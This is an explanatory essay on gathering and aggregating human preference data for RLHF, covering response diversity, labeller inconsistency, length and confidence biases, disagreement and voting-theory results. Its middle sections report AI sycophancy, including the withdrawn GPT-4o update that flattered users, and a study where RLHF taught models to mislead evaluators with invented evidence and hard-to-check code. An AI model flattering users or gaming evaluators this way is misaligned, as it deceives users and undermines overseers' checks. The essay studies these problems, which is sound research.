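Fresh responses don't improve coverage much if they all take the same approach. Suppose someone tells a chatbot that they are struggling with a loss. Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If both replies are secular, the labeller's choice may reveal a preference about tone or length, but not about religion.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens. The researchers surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, on subjects such as travel and writing, and chose among four responses to each. One was a standard response from a Llama model. The researchers had curated the other three so that two expressed opposite values and one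 was balanced.

The analysis focused on two contrasts from research on the World Values Survey: secular versus traditional values, and self-expression versus survival values (an emphasis on economic and physical security). People in every country varied widely on both. The researchers then gave the same prompts to 21 language models, 20 times each, and used GPT-4o to classify the responses. In English, nearly all the models' average scores fell on the secular and self-expression side.

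Only 41% of the people's scores fell within the range of the models' scores. This doesn't mean that people would reject the models' responses 59% of the time. The main analysis left out every case where someone chose the standard Llama response, which may exaggerate the difference between people and the models. The result still shows that typical responses represent a narrow part of what people choose when they have more options.

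More random sampling did not reliably help, since changing individual words may not change the values behind a response. The researchers instead asked one model to write four responses together and to "represent diverse values". They call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of response makes another of that kind less likely. The prompt did not name any of the values they were measuring.

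With ordinary sampling, a set of four responses included at least one traditional response 15% of the time and at least one emphasising security 30% of the time. The new prompt raised these figures to 60% and 53%. If a traditional response is equally likely on every prompt, ordinary sampling would need about 23 responses to have a 60% chance of including one, far more than a labeller could reasonably compare.

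The researchers then tested whether more varied responses help a model learn a particular set of values. They took prompts from PRISM, a preference dataset, and used GPT-4o to choose the responses closest to each value. Models fine-tuned on ordinary responses beat the original model at expressing the value only about half the time, even when the responses came from 21 different models. Models fine-tuned on varied responses from a single model beat it about 70 to 90% of the time. The same AI judge labelled the training data and scored the results, which is acceptable for testing what a model can learn from a set of responses but doesn't show that people would prefer the new models.

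Finally, Zhang and colleagues used the method to collect *Community Alignment*, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people in the same five countries. The workers earned $28 to $90 an hour, depending on country and education. For the first message of each conversation, they chose among three varied responses and one standard one. They wrote the later messages themselves, which added prompts the researchers might not have thought of.

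About two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English, and 44% include a written explanation of the choice. At least ten people compared responses to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see whether people disagree about the same responses. In PRISM, which has 27,172 comparisons, only one person judged the responses to each prompt.

One drawback of asking for varied responses is that some will be unlike anything the model normally writes. Sun and colleagues' results suggest using such responses early and moving to the model's own later. Keeping a standard response in each set, as *Community Alignment* does, also lets people compare what the model would usually write with what it could have written.

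### Checking for gaps

A developer can find which kinds of prompts are missing by sorting a few hundred recent user prompts by topic, language and difficulty, and comparing the proportions with those in the dataset. Prompts that need an unusual kind of answer should have their own category. Otherwise, a question about eating socks after meditation might be counted under "health", and the dataset could appear to have enough prompts like it.

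Developers can easily detect when the responses they have collected are outdated. Labellers compare about 400 new pairs from the current model, and the developer checks whether the reward model predicts these choices as well as it predicts older ones that it did not train on. At an accuracy of around 70%, 400 comparisons give a margin of error of about 4.5 percentage points. If accuracy is much lower on the new pairs, it is time to collect more data, though part of the drop may be due to the new responses being closer in quality.

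A program can find missing links by joining the responses to each prompt that labellers compared, then looking for groups that no comparison connects. A developer can also train several reward models on the same comparisons with different random settings. If the models fit the data equally well but rank a new pair differently, the data probably don't determine which response is better. Agreement is weaker evidence that the data do, because models with the same starting point can make the same error.

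None of these checks will find a kind of response that the model never writes. To identify one, labellers need a way to say that something is missing from all the options, or to write the response they wanted.

### Close pairs or clear ones

Comparing two responses gives little information about the gap between their scores when one is clearly better. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the information from one comparison is p(1 − p), where p is the chance that the first response wins. Comparing an evenly matched pair therefore gives about 14 times as much information as comparing a pair whose scores differ by 4.

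A single label is least reliable when the two responses are close in quality. Pairs with a clear difference are easier to label correctly and teach the reward model what a bad response looks like, but a wrong label on one has a large effect on training. Christiano and colleagues limited this effect by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time.

In Pukdee and colleagues' simulations, always using very weak or very strong responses as the rejected ones lowered connectivity because the same few responses kept appearing.

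Studies of direct preference optimization disagree on how large the gap in quality between the chosen and rejected responses should be. Pan and colleagues cite two studies in which larger gaps helped and two in which moderate gaps did. They suggest, plausibly, that the quality of the chosen response matters more than the gap. In their experiments, improving the chosen responses consistently helped, while changing the quality of the rejected ones made little difference. Pairing the best and worst of several responses produces a large gap, but it may work mainly because the chosen response is better.

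Labellers can pick better responses if they are shown more than two at a time. If quality follows a bell curve and labellers choose correctly, the best of four responses is on average 1.03 standard deviations better than a typical one, nearly twice the gain from the best of two. Labellers have to read twice as much, but each choice also compares the winner with three other responses instead of one.

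A developer could also choose the pairs that seem most informative. Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models, generated ten times as many pairs as they needed, and asked people to compare the pairs on which the models disagreed most. On some tasks this worked worse than choosing pairs at random. Random pairs are a sensible default, and a developer who selects pairs otherwise should still choose some at random to check whether the selection helps.

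## Checking that a labeller's choice is stable and well informed

Even when the two responses are well chosen, the labeller may guess or make a mistake, and nothing in the dataset distinguishes the resulting label from a considered judgement.

Suppose several labellers compare two answers to the question about how much paracetamol a toddler can take. One has a settled preference for short, direct medical advice, picks the shorter answer, and would pick it again next month. Another has never thought about how medical advice should read and picks the friendlier answer because its tone stands out. This labeller formed the preference on the spot and could have chosen the other answer if something else had stood out. A third sees no difference that matters and picks an answer only because the form requires one. A fourth cares only about the dose but picks the answer with the wrong dose because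 it looks more authoritative, which is a mistake by the labeller's own standards.

The mistaken choice may also feel like the easiest, because labellers can see tone, length and layout at a glance. A labeller who judges by appearance can be quick, confident and consistent, so repeating the question can expose a guess but not this kind of mistake. To detect it, the developer has to find out whether the labeller would choose differently with more time or knowledge.

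### Repeating the same comparison

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had ten people repeat a total of 75 comparisons after three days, without seeing their earlier answers. Both responses in each pair answered a question from the person's own ChatGPT history, but only one drew on stored facts about that person. People preferred the same response again in 51 of the 75 cases (68.0%). The rate was 73.9% (34 of 46) when they had first called the response "much better" and 58.6% (17 of 29) when they had called it "slightly better".

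That sounds close to the 50% that pure guessing would give, but it is compatible with fairly clear preferences. If someone picks their usual favourite with probability p on each occasion, the two choices match with probability

p² + (1 − p)²

This equals 68% when p is 80%. For the slight preferences, p is about 71%. So a choice that often changes can still contain useful information, as Thurstone's method assumes. The calculation treats all pairs as alike and ignores the answer "about the same". People who switched to that answer count as having changed their choice, although they did not reverse it.

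The gap between strong and slight preferences is about 15 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 22, so it could easily be due to chance. The researchers still dropped the slight preferences and built their reward model on 291 strong ones. If slight preferences do point the same way about 71% of the time, keeping them but giving them less weight might have been better.

### Four kinds of answer

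Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should check whether labellers' answers are preferences at all before working out how to combine them. They propose four categories, and used them to classify 44 cases in which someone had rated an identical exchange with a chatbot more than once and given scores at least 15 points apart:

| Category | What it means | Example of conflicting scores | Share of the 44 cases |
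|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The person has no preference and answers because the task demands it | A chatbot's reply to "Hello": 10, 50 and 100 | 57% |
| Constructed preference | The person forms a preference on the spot from whatever stands out | A neutral reply about whether Kanye is a good role model: 87 and 54 | 32% |
| Measurement artifact | The answer comes from a problem with the task, such as confusion about it | A reply that only repeated the prompt: 47 and 1 | 9% |
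| Genuine preference | The person has a real attitude, though it may not be firm yet | A reply agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person: 63 and 85 | 2% |

The percentages describe only cases that were already inconsistent, so they don't mean that 2% of all labels are genuine. The line between the top two categories also depends partly on the researchers' view of whether the content gives anyone a reason to have a preference. And the scheme has no separate category for the paracetamol mistake, so a labeller who misses the same wrong dose twice would look like someone with a genuine preference.

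To measure how common inconsistency is, Ghafouri and colleagues used software to find pairs of prompts with similar meanings that the same person had rated. In PRISM, 20% of the paired ratings differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is, 36% did. The PluriHarms figure is hard to interpret because it comes from only seven pairs of prompts, and in four of them one prompt was more harmful than the other, so a gap was appropriate. The other three pairs give a better measure because their prompts differed only in wording. For those, 16.7% of the paired ratings were more than 30 points apart. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown.

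Inconsistent people also tended to be more lenient. Those with below-median inconsistency gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average than the rest. Part of the link could arise because someone who rates nearly every prompt close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Removing the most inconsistent people flipped the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. The choice of whom to exclude can therefore matter a lot, but this doesn't show that the new verdicts are better, and removing people at random would also flip some close majorities. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering labellers this way produces a better reward model. They found no demographic or psychological trait that predicted inconsistency well, so developers can't simply screen for it when hiring.

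All of these figures come from ratings, which can change while preferences stay the same. A person who rates a reply 87 on Monday and 54 on Friday might still choose it over the same rival on both days. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many comparisons are sound, particularly when one reply is clearly better. They require that labellers share an understanding of what they are judging, already have stable views about it, and can express those views accurately through the task. They expect more trouble with political neutrality, emotional support and controversial advice, where people may never have decided what they want.

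### Reasons people give for choices they did not make

Asking labellers to explain a choice may not be a reliable way to check it. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested this by having fifty people compare pairs of chatbot responses and, on some trials, justify their choice on the next page. On four trials per person, that page secretly showed the rejected response, labelled as the one they had selected. People failed to point this out in 91% of the 200 swaps.

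One labeller chose an answer that linked Lucifer's title "morning star" to Venus. The next page showed the answer they had rejected, which called Lucifer a planet and the brightest object in the night sky after the moon and sun. The labeller praised this second answer as specific and accurate.

A fluent explanation is weak evidence that someone had a good reason when they chose, but the result doesn't show that the original choices were arbitrary. Participants couldn't see the two responses side by side when they wrote their reasons, and some gave reasons that fitted the response they had originally chosen. These participants may have remembered their preference without noticing the swap, or noticed it and said nothing.

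Wu also describes a 1977 experiment in which people chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, and nobody mentioned position as a reason. Similar habits can affect labellers' choices when one response appears on the left of the screen and another on the right. Suppose a labeller clicks on the left-hand response 20% of the time regardless of which response they prefer. If the order is random, half of those clicks will match the labeller's real preference, and 10% of all the labels will be wrong. If the newer model's response always appears on the left, all those clicks will favour the newer model.

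### Length

People may choose a longer response because it contains more or because it only appears to. Yang and colleagues partly separated these possibilities by returning to their legal drafting tasks, where the better draft had been longer in 99.3% of comparisons. They had an AI model regenerate the weaker draft to be longer than the better one by about as many words as it had been shorter. Twelve lawyers then repeated 300 of their earlier comparisons with the new drafts. They chose the better draft 43.7% of the time, down from 70.3%.

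If quality adds Q to the better draft's 50% chance of winning, and being longer adds L, then

before: 0.5 + Q + L = 0.703

after: 0.5 + Q − L = 0.437

This gives an L of 13.3 percentage points and a Q of 7.0. On these assumptions, length accounts for about two-thirds of the lawyers' original preference for the better drafts, and with equal lengths the better draft would win only 57% of the time. The true effect of appearance is probably smaller, because the longer versions may also have contained more useful analysis, but this result still weakens the earlier evidence that comparisons measure quality much better than rubrics do. Yang and colleagues suggest that comparing may also have been quick partly because the lawyers took shortcuts, such as favouring the longer draft.

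*Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found that people's preferred answers to clinical questions were systematically longer, and that their preferences were negatively associated with the qualities most important for safety. The study didn't vary the length of the answers, so it can't show that length caused people's choices.

### Confidence and formatting

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, gave each of 800 people one AI-written explanation of a moral judgement about an image and a short text. They had inserted errors into some explanations and varied only the wording that expressed certainty, from "perhaps" to "without doubt". Confident wording made people less likely to report an error. The logistic regression coefficient was −0.49, which would lower a 50% chance of reporting an error under neutral wording to 38% under confident wording. People's stated trust in the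 system barely changed, so asking labellers whether an answer seems trustworthy would not have revealed the effect.

Labellers may rate a model lower for admitting uncertainty. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), people read messages from a player placing pieces in a puzzle and judged, on a scale of 0 to 100, whether a placement was right. Their ratings averaged 77.6 after generic messages, 67.3 after more detailed ones and 56.1 after hedged ones. But hedging helped them tell right placements from wrong ones. They rated both the same after generic messages, but rated the right ones 27.7 points higher after hedged messages. A labeller who picks whichever answer seems more likely to be correct could therefore teach a model to drop the hedges that help people spot its errors.

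There is less evidence on formatting. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes a French government website where people compare chatbots, warns that emojis and formatting may influence votes but does not measure the effect. A developer could measure it by writing one response both with and without headings and emojis, then having different labellers compare each version with the same competing response.

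### Flattery and the withdrawn GPT-4o update

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) compared four versions of one model. They told one version to put accuracy ahead of agreement while staying respectful, one to flatter the user mildly, and one to flatter the user strongly. The default version got no special instructions. All four scored about the same on ordinary knowledge questions. When a simulated user repeatedly pushed for a wrong answer, final accuracy was 81.9% for the accuracy-first version, 59.6% for the default, 44.7% for mild flattery and 8.7% for strong flattery.

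Two hundred people then discussed topics such as a four-day working week with one of the versions and rated it on five-point scales. The accuracy-first version scored lower than the strong flatterer for respect (3.66 against 4.47) and lower than the default for satisfaction (3.76 against 4.41). The flattering versions did not score significantly higher than the default, which already agreed with users a great deal. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), by contrast, people rated flattering responses 9% higher in quality and were 13% more willing to use the model again.

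People rated whole conversations, while Naveed and Fain measured accuracy on different tasks. People may have disliked the accuracy-first version's tone without minding that it disagreed. Still, the study shows that satisfaction can be a poor guide to whether a model will stick to a correct answer.

OpenAI ran into this problem with an update to GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model. It finished releasing the update on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

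OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model update that added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It also reported that the model's memory of a user could make flattery worse in some cases. This was an early assessment, and OpenAI did not publish an experiment separating the causes.

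The checks before release had missed the problem too. OpenAI tries out new models on a small number of users and looks at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between side-by-side responses, and how much they use the model. The users who tried this one seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery and went ahead because of the positive signals from users. It later called this the wrong decision. A larger trial would not have helped, because it would only have measured more precisely what people like in the moment. Paid labellers who judge other people's conversations are probably less exposed to this bias, because the flattery isn't aimed at them.

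### Errors the labeller cannot see

Some errors are hard to notice even for people who are looking for them. In the experiment by Park and colleagues, people reported an error in 69.0% of explanations that contradicted themselves and 66.3% of those with invented details, but only 39.4% of those that left out a necessary step. Omissions are hard to catch because the reader has to know what should have been there. People also reported errors in 15.5% of explanations that had none.

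A more serious worry is that training makes errors harder to see. If labellers reward wrong answers that look right, the model may learn to produce more of them. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. Thirty-five people had three minutes to judge each answer with the passage in front of them. Ten students had ten minutes to judge each program, and could write tests and run it. RLHF barely improved the models' accuracy, but it made people approve more of the wrong answers:

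| Task | What training rewarded | Wrong answers approved before RLHF | Wrong answers approved after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | A model of people's judgements on the same kind of task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions | A model of Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | Passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, the question-answering model invented more convincing evidence, including statistics. The programs became harder to read, so the students relied more on their own tests, and some faulty programs passed those tests.

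These results are weaker evidence about ordinary RLHF than they first appear. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* (Lukas Fluri, Aaryan Chandna and Micah Carroll, ICLR Blogposts) explains that the training code cut the passages so short that 86 to 88% of them no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models were never given the passages, so training could reward plausible arguments but could not reliably reward correct ones. The code also truncated about 30% of the programming problems.

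Fluri and colleagues reran the version based on Chatbot Arena votes with full passages, a newer model and some other changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. They did not repeat the tests with people, so nobody knows whether that model's remaining errors were more persuasive. The first author of the original study defended the missing passages by saying that human judges in earlier work had not seen the full text either. That is a reasonable point about labellers who lack the source material, but the original paper did not mention this limitation. Together, the results suggest that a model is more likely to learn to persuade when its judges cannot check the answer.

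### A procedure for checking choices

It isn't enough to watch the reward model's accuracy. When Wu reversed 10% of the labels in a training set at random, accuracy on test comparisons fell by only 0.9 percentage points. Developers need to test the choices directly, and the available checks find different problems:

| Check | What it detects | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat some pairs after a few days | Guesses and unstable preferences | A mistake the labeller makes both times |
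| Swap the order of the responses | A habit of favouring one position | Habits that have nothing to do with position |
| Reword a prompt without changing its meaning | Preferences that depend on wording | A misunderstanding that affects both versions |
| Include pairs with known answers | Carelessness and missing knowledge | Problems with questions that have no right answer |
| Allow "cannot tell" | Choices the labeller knows are guesses | Confident mistakes |
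| Give extra time and tools for a sample | Errors caused by haste | Errors that require expertise to see |
| Have an expert review a sample | Errors that other labellers cannot see | Anything that also misleads experts, such as length |

Repeated comparisons are more useful for judging a type of prompt than for judging a labeller. If someone repeats 20 comparisons and makes the same choice in 80% of them, the margin of error is about 18 percentage points, far too wide to justify dropping that person. A few hundred repeats pooled across labellers can show that choices about, say, emotional support are much less stable than choices about computer code. The order of the responses should be random in all comparisons. Showing some pairs again on a different day with the order swapped reveals how often labellers choose the same side rather than the same response. Some of them will have changed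 their minds, and repeats in the same order show how often that happens.

Known-answer pairs should include errors that are hard to spot, because obvious ones catch only labellers who aren't paying attention. A developer can copy a correct response and plant one error in the copy, as Park and colleagues did, then ask labellers to choose between the two. Making the faulty copy longer or more confident in some pairs shows whether labellers favour those qualities over accuracy. If they usually prefer the correct version when the two look alike, but not when the wrong one is longer, the developer can warn them against being swayed by length.

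"Cannot tell" should be a separate option from "equally good". Otherwise, a labeller who has checked two doses and found both correct would give the same answer as one who has no idea about either. Ghafouri and colleagues cite survey research that found adding a "don't know" option can dramatically change the pattern of answers. Some labellers will choose "cannot tell" to avoid work, and including pairs with known answers will show which labellers do this.

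Time limits should reflect how long checking takes. The passages used by Wen and colleagues averaged about 5,000 tokens, far more than most people can read carefully in three minutes. Labellers also need the source document, a search engine or a way to run code, depending on the task. These won't always be enough, as they weren't for the students who had ten minutes and working programs. So an expert without a time limit should review a sample of comparisons for each type of prompt, ideally without seeing the labellers' choices. If the expert often disagrees with those choices because the labellers missed errors, experts should take over the comparisons for that type of prompt.

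## Measuring disagreement between labellers and combining their choices

Labellers often choose different responses even when they have enough time, the right documents and relevant expertise. A developer can detect these disagreements only by having several people make the same comparison. The developer must then work out whether the disagreements are mistakes and how to turn conflicting choices into training data.

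### How often people agree

When Stiennon and colleagues collected comparisons of Reddit summaries, two labellers chose the same summary 72% of the time. The researchers, who had written the instructions, agreed 73% of the time, with a standard error of 4 points. They agreed about 95% of the time on comparisons they had discussed. Discussion lets people point out errors others missed, but they may also persuade one another or give way, so the higher agreement doesn't show that 95% of comparisons have a right answer.

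InstructGPT's training labellers agreed about 73% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues also hired a second group only for testing, who agreed 77.3% of the time, although only the first group had passed a screening test. In Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), researchers and crowdworkers agreed about 63% of the time. The lowest figures come from *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), where researchers agreed with labellers on 46% of summary tasks and 38% of sentiment tasks.

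The 2019 figures look terrible, but guessing would have produced 25% agreement on those tasks, compared with 50% when there are two options. A simple correction is to ask how far agreement has moved from guessing towards 100%:

(agreement − agreement by guessing) / (1 − agreement by guessing)

| What people judged | Who was compared | Agreement | By guessing | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries, 2020 | Two labellers | 72% | 50% | 0.44 |
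| InstructGPT responses | Two training labellers | 72.6% | 50% | 0.45 |
| InstructGPT responses | Two test labellers | 77.3% | 50% | 0.55 |
| Anthropic's assistant | Researcher and crowdworker | 63% | 50% | 0.26 |
| Summaries, 2019 | Researcher and labeller | 46% | 25% | 0.28 |
| Sentiment, 2019 | Researcher and labeller | 38% | 25% | 0.17 |

After the correction, 46% agreement on the 2019 summaries is slightly better than Anthropic's 63%. The studies also differed in other ways. The rate at which Stiennon and colleagues agreed with each other ranged from about 65% when both summaries came from the same trained model to about 80% when one was written by the original poster. They also trained labellers to agree with them and dismissed the worst performers. Anthropic let crowdworkers decide what counted as helpful, and selected them mainly for the quality of their conversations.

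Agreement also depends on what labellers are judging. In *RMB* (2024), a test of reward models, annotators agreed on 70% of comparisons about helpfulness and 86% of those about harmlessness. In *HREF* (2024), a test of how well models follow instructions, agreement averaged 67.0% but ranged from 59.5% to 74.3% across 11 kinds of task. A developer can therefore raise the agreement rate by choosing easier pairs or more like-minded labellers, without making the data more useful.

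### Why three votes help less than expected

If labellers sometimes make mistakes, an obvious remedy is to ask three of them and take the majority choice. Suppose each matches the researchers 72% of the time and their errors are independent. The majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

0.72³ + 3 × 0.72² × 0.28 ≈ 0.81

Stiennon and colleagues tried this on the comparisons that enough people had labelled, and the match with researchers rose from 72% to only 77%.

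Pairs that mislead several labellers at once could produce this shortfall. Suppose each labeller matches the researchers on 85% of ordinary pairs, which make up four-fifths of the data. On the remaining fifth, the worse summary reads well but contains an error that few people notice, and each labeller matches the researchers only 20% of the time. A single labeller still averages 72%. Taking the majority vote raises agreement with the researchers to 94% on the ordinary pairs but lowers it to 10% on the misleading ones, which gives 77% overall.

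The researchers' own inconsistency could also explain much of the gap. If two researchers agree 73% of the time because each picks the usual favourite with the same probability, that probability is about 84%. Even a panel of labellers that always picked that favourite would then match a given researcher only 84% of the time. With this limit, a three-person majority whose members made errors independently would match a researcher about 78% of the time, close to the observed 77%. The calculation is rough because the 73% comes from a different subset of the data, but it means the shortfall alone isn't proof that many pairs were misleading.

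### Errors, unclear requests and different tastes

If two labellers disagree about a paracetamol dose, at least one of them is wrong. If they disagree about when Malaysia became independent, both 1957 and 1963 are defensible, because Malaya became independent in 1957 and joined with other territories to form Malaysia in 1963. If one prefers a short answer and the other a long one, there may be nothing to correct. In *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, Xu, Santosh and Plank reserve the word "error" for labels with an invalid cause, such as a misread instruction or a wrong click, and argue that developers should preserve other variation.

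Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, tried to find out how common each cause of disagreement is. They used two datasets with several judgements per pair: MultiPref, which has four annotators for each of about 10,000 pairs, and HelpSteer2, which has three to five for each of about 12,000. Leaving out cases where nobody felt strongly, annotators disagreed about which response was better on 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. On 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, each response was significantly preferred by at least one annotator. They then sorted samples of the disagreements by cause. A disagreement could have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

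| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Length or amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusing for safety reasons | 16% | 0% |
| Refusing because of the model's abilities | 4% | 4% |
| Whether to comply or refuse | 5% | 4% |
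| Which of two refusals is better | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

Most of these disagreements involve style, and relatively few involve errors. But the researchers judged the causes from the examples, and three of them agreed only moderately when they sorted the same 50 disagreements from each dataset. Disagreements over answers of different lengths also may not reflect different tastes, since some labellers may choose the longer answer only because it looks thorough. The table is good evidence that disagreement is not mostly random noise, but weaker evidence that people would still disagree after checking the answers carefully.

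Some disagreement comes from the question labellers are asked. If they are asked only which response is better, they may weigh helpfulness against safety differently. *Safe RLHF* (2023) reported that crowdworkers agreed 61.7% of the time when asked for one overall preference. When asked about helpfulness and safety separately, they agreed 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety.

People may also disagree about which response is best but still accept several of them. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysian participants whether responses to local questions were acceptable. Each of the 107 prompts had three responses and three judges. On 79% of prompts, at least two responses had majority support, so picking one winner would discard a response that most judges accepted.

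Participants accepted 65% of all the responses they saw. If every response had that same chance of acceptance, about 80% of prompts would have two or more majority-supported responses, which is close to the 79% observed. The result shows that people often accept more than one answer, but it is not itself evidence that different cultural viewpoints explain their choices.

Asking labellers to repeat comparisons can help separate chance from lasting differences between them. If labellers give the same answer to a repeated comparison 85% of the time, but two different labellers agree only 72% of the time, some of them must have stable but different views. Those views could still rest on mistakes, so the developer should show both sides the relevant evidence and see who changes their answer.

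### What one score does with a conflict

Suppose a model can give a short answer (A), a medium one (B) or a long one (C). Sixty per cent of people like brevity and rank them A, B, C. The other 40% want more detail and rank them B, C, A. Most people therefore prefer A to both B and C.

If labellers compare all three pairs equally often, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores are about 0.31 for B, 0 for A and −1.24 for C, so training would favour B. The fit gets the majority's choice between A and B wrong:

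| Pair | People who prefer the first response | Bradley–Terry prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 60% | 42% |
| A against C | 60% | 78% |
| B against C | 100% | 82% |

Averaged over its two opponents, B wins 70% of comparisons, A wins 60% and C wins 20%. B comes first because it beats C every time, while A loses to C among the 40% who dislike short answers. If the developer drops C, only the comparison between A and B remains and A comes first, even though nobody's opinion of A or B has changed.

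Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that this holds generally. With unlimited data, randomly chosen pairs and a reward model flexible enough to give any response any score, Bradley–Terry training ranks responses by their average chance of beating the others. Voting theorists call this rule the Borda count. This result depends on comparing the pairs equally often. In the example, A and B tie if people compare A with B twice as often as each of the other pairs, and A wins if they compare them more often still.

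Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a choice but isn't in the reward model's input. For example, a college-admissions chatbot might have mostly wealthy users, who prefer other content to information about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States. If the reward model has no data on family income, the chatbot learns to avoid mentioning the grants. This slightly improves the answers for most users, but some students may never learn how to pay for college.

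The Borda count also gives labellers a reason to misreport their preferences. If the 60% who like short answers pretend to rank the responses A, C, B, then A's average is still 60%, while B's falls to 40% and C's rises to 50%, so the short answer now wins. This works only if enough labellers know how others will vote and want to influence the result.

B may still be the right answer, since everyone ranks it first or second, while 40% of people rank A last. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) notes that the Borda count also respects unanimous preferences, so it never puts C above B when everyone prefers B. But the choice between A and B can depend on which other responses happen to be in the dataset, which should worry a developer.

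Most datasets have only one label per pair. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof that RLHF respects pairwise majorities in that case. This is a weak guarantee, because the "majority" for each pair is a single person. A reward model also learns from similar prompts, so it still averages the choices of people who may want different things.

Giving each response a single score cannot always represent a group's preferences. If a third of people rank three responses A, B, C, another third B, C, A and the rest C, A, B, then two-thirds prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C and two-thirds prefer C to A, which forms a cycle. Bradley–Terry training on all the pairs gives all three responses the same score. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that such a cycle must exist whenever no response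 beats all the others.

### How much average welfare can be lost

Counting votes also ignores how much each person cares. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure how much harm this can do. They score how good each response is for each person with a utility between 0 and 1. Distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best average utility any model could achieve to the trained model's average utility. A distortion of 1 means no loss, and a distortion of 2 means that, in the worst case, people get half the average utility they could have had.

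They assume that each person follows a Bradley–Terry formula based on their own utilities:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(β(u(A) − u(B)))

The number β sets how reliably people choose what is better for them. At β = 5, someone picks the better of two responses 92% of the time when the responses differ in utility by 0.5, and 99% of the time when they differ by 1.

Suppose 60% of people get a utility of 0.5 from response A and 0 from response B, while the other 40% get 0 from A and 1 from B. B's average utility is 0.4, which is 1.33 times A's average of 0.3. But A wins about 56% of comparisons, so training would favour A. This happens because the 40% who prefer B care twice as much but are only slightly more consistent in their choices.

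Asking more people to make one comparison each doesn't solve this problem. A population in which everyone slightly prefers A could produce the same 56%, and then A really would be better. Gölz and colleagues prove that, with one comparison per person, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

This limit is 1.08 at β = 1 and 2.53 at β = 5, and a method called Nash learning from human feedback reaches it. The method looks for a response, or a random mixture of responses, that no alternative beats in pairwise votes. In the example with three answer lengths, it picks A whether or not C is included. It would also pick A in the example with utilities, so it doesn't remove the loss.

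For standard RLHF, the worst-case distortion is at least about β when β is large, which is roughly twice the limit. When training must also keep the model close to its starting point, the distortion can grow exponentially with β, and for some ways of choosing pairs it is unbounded. Researchers constructed these worst cases, so they don't show how much welfare any real chatbot loses. The measure also assumes that one person's utility can be compared with another's, which not everyone accepts.

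As in Thurstone's method, repeated comparisons by the same person can reveal strength of preference. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) proves that the number of repeats needed per person and task grows only with the logarithm of 1/Δ, where Δ is the smallest difference in average utility that matters. With a simpler method of averaging the estimates, the number can grow with 1/Δ².

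The proof treats repeated answers as independent, but someone who remembers a choice will probably repeat it. Aiyer and Shao also note that an early Chatbot Arena dataset had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each. Asking people directly how much they care seems more practical, although it is hard to make everyone use the same scale.

### Majority votes and filtering

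Developers can combine conflicting choices in several ways, and each loses something:

| Method | What it keeps | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | The most common choice | The size of the majority and what the minority wanted |
| Removing disputed pairs | Choices that nearly everyone shares | The cases where people want different things |
| Soft labels | The share of people who chose each response | Whether an even split means indifference or strong opposing views |
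| Predicted distributions | How much opinions of a response vary | Who holds which opinion |
| Separate models for groups | Differences between groups | Data for each group, and differences within groups |
| Protecting the worst-off group | A minimum standard for every group | Some satisfaction on average |

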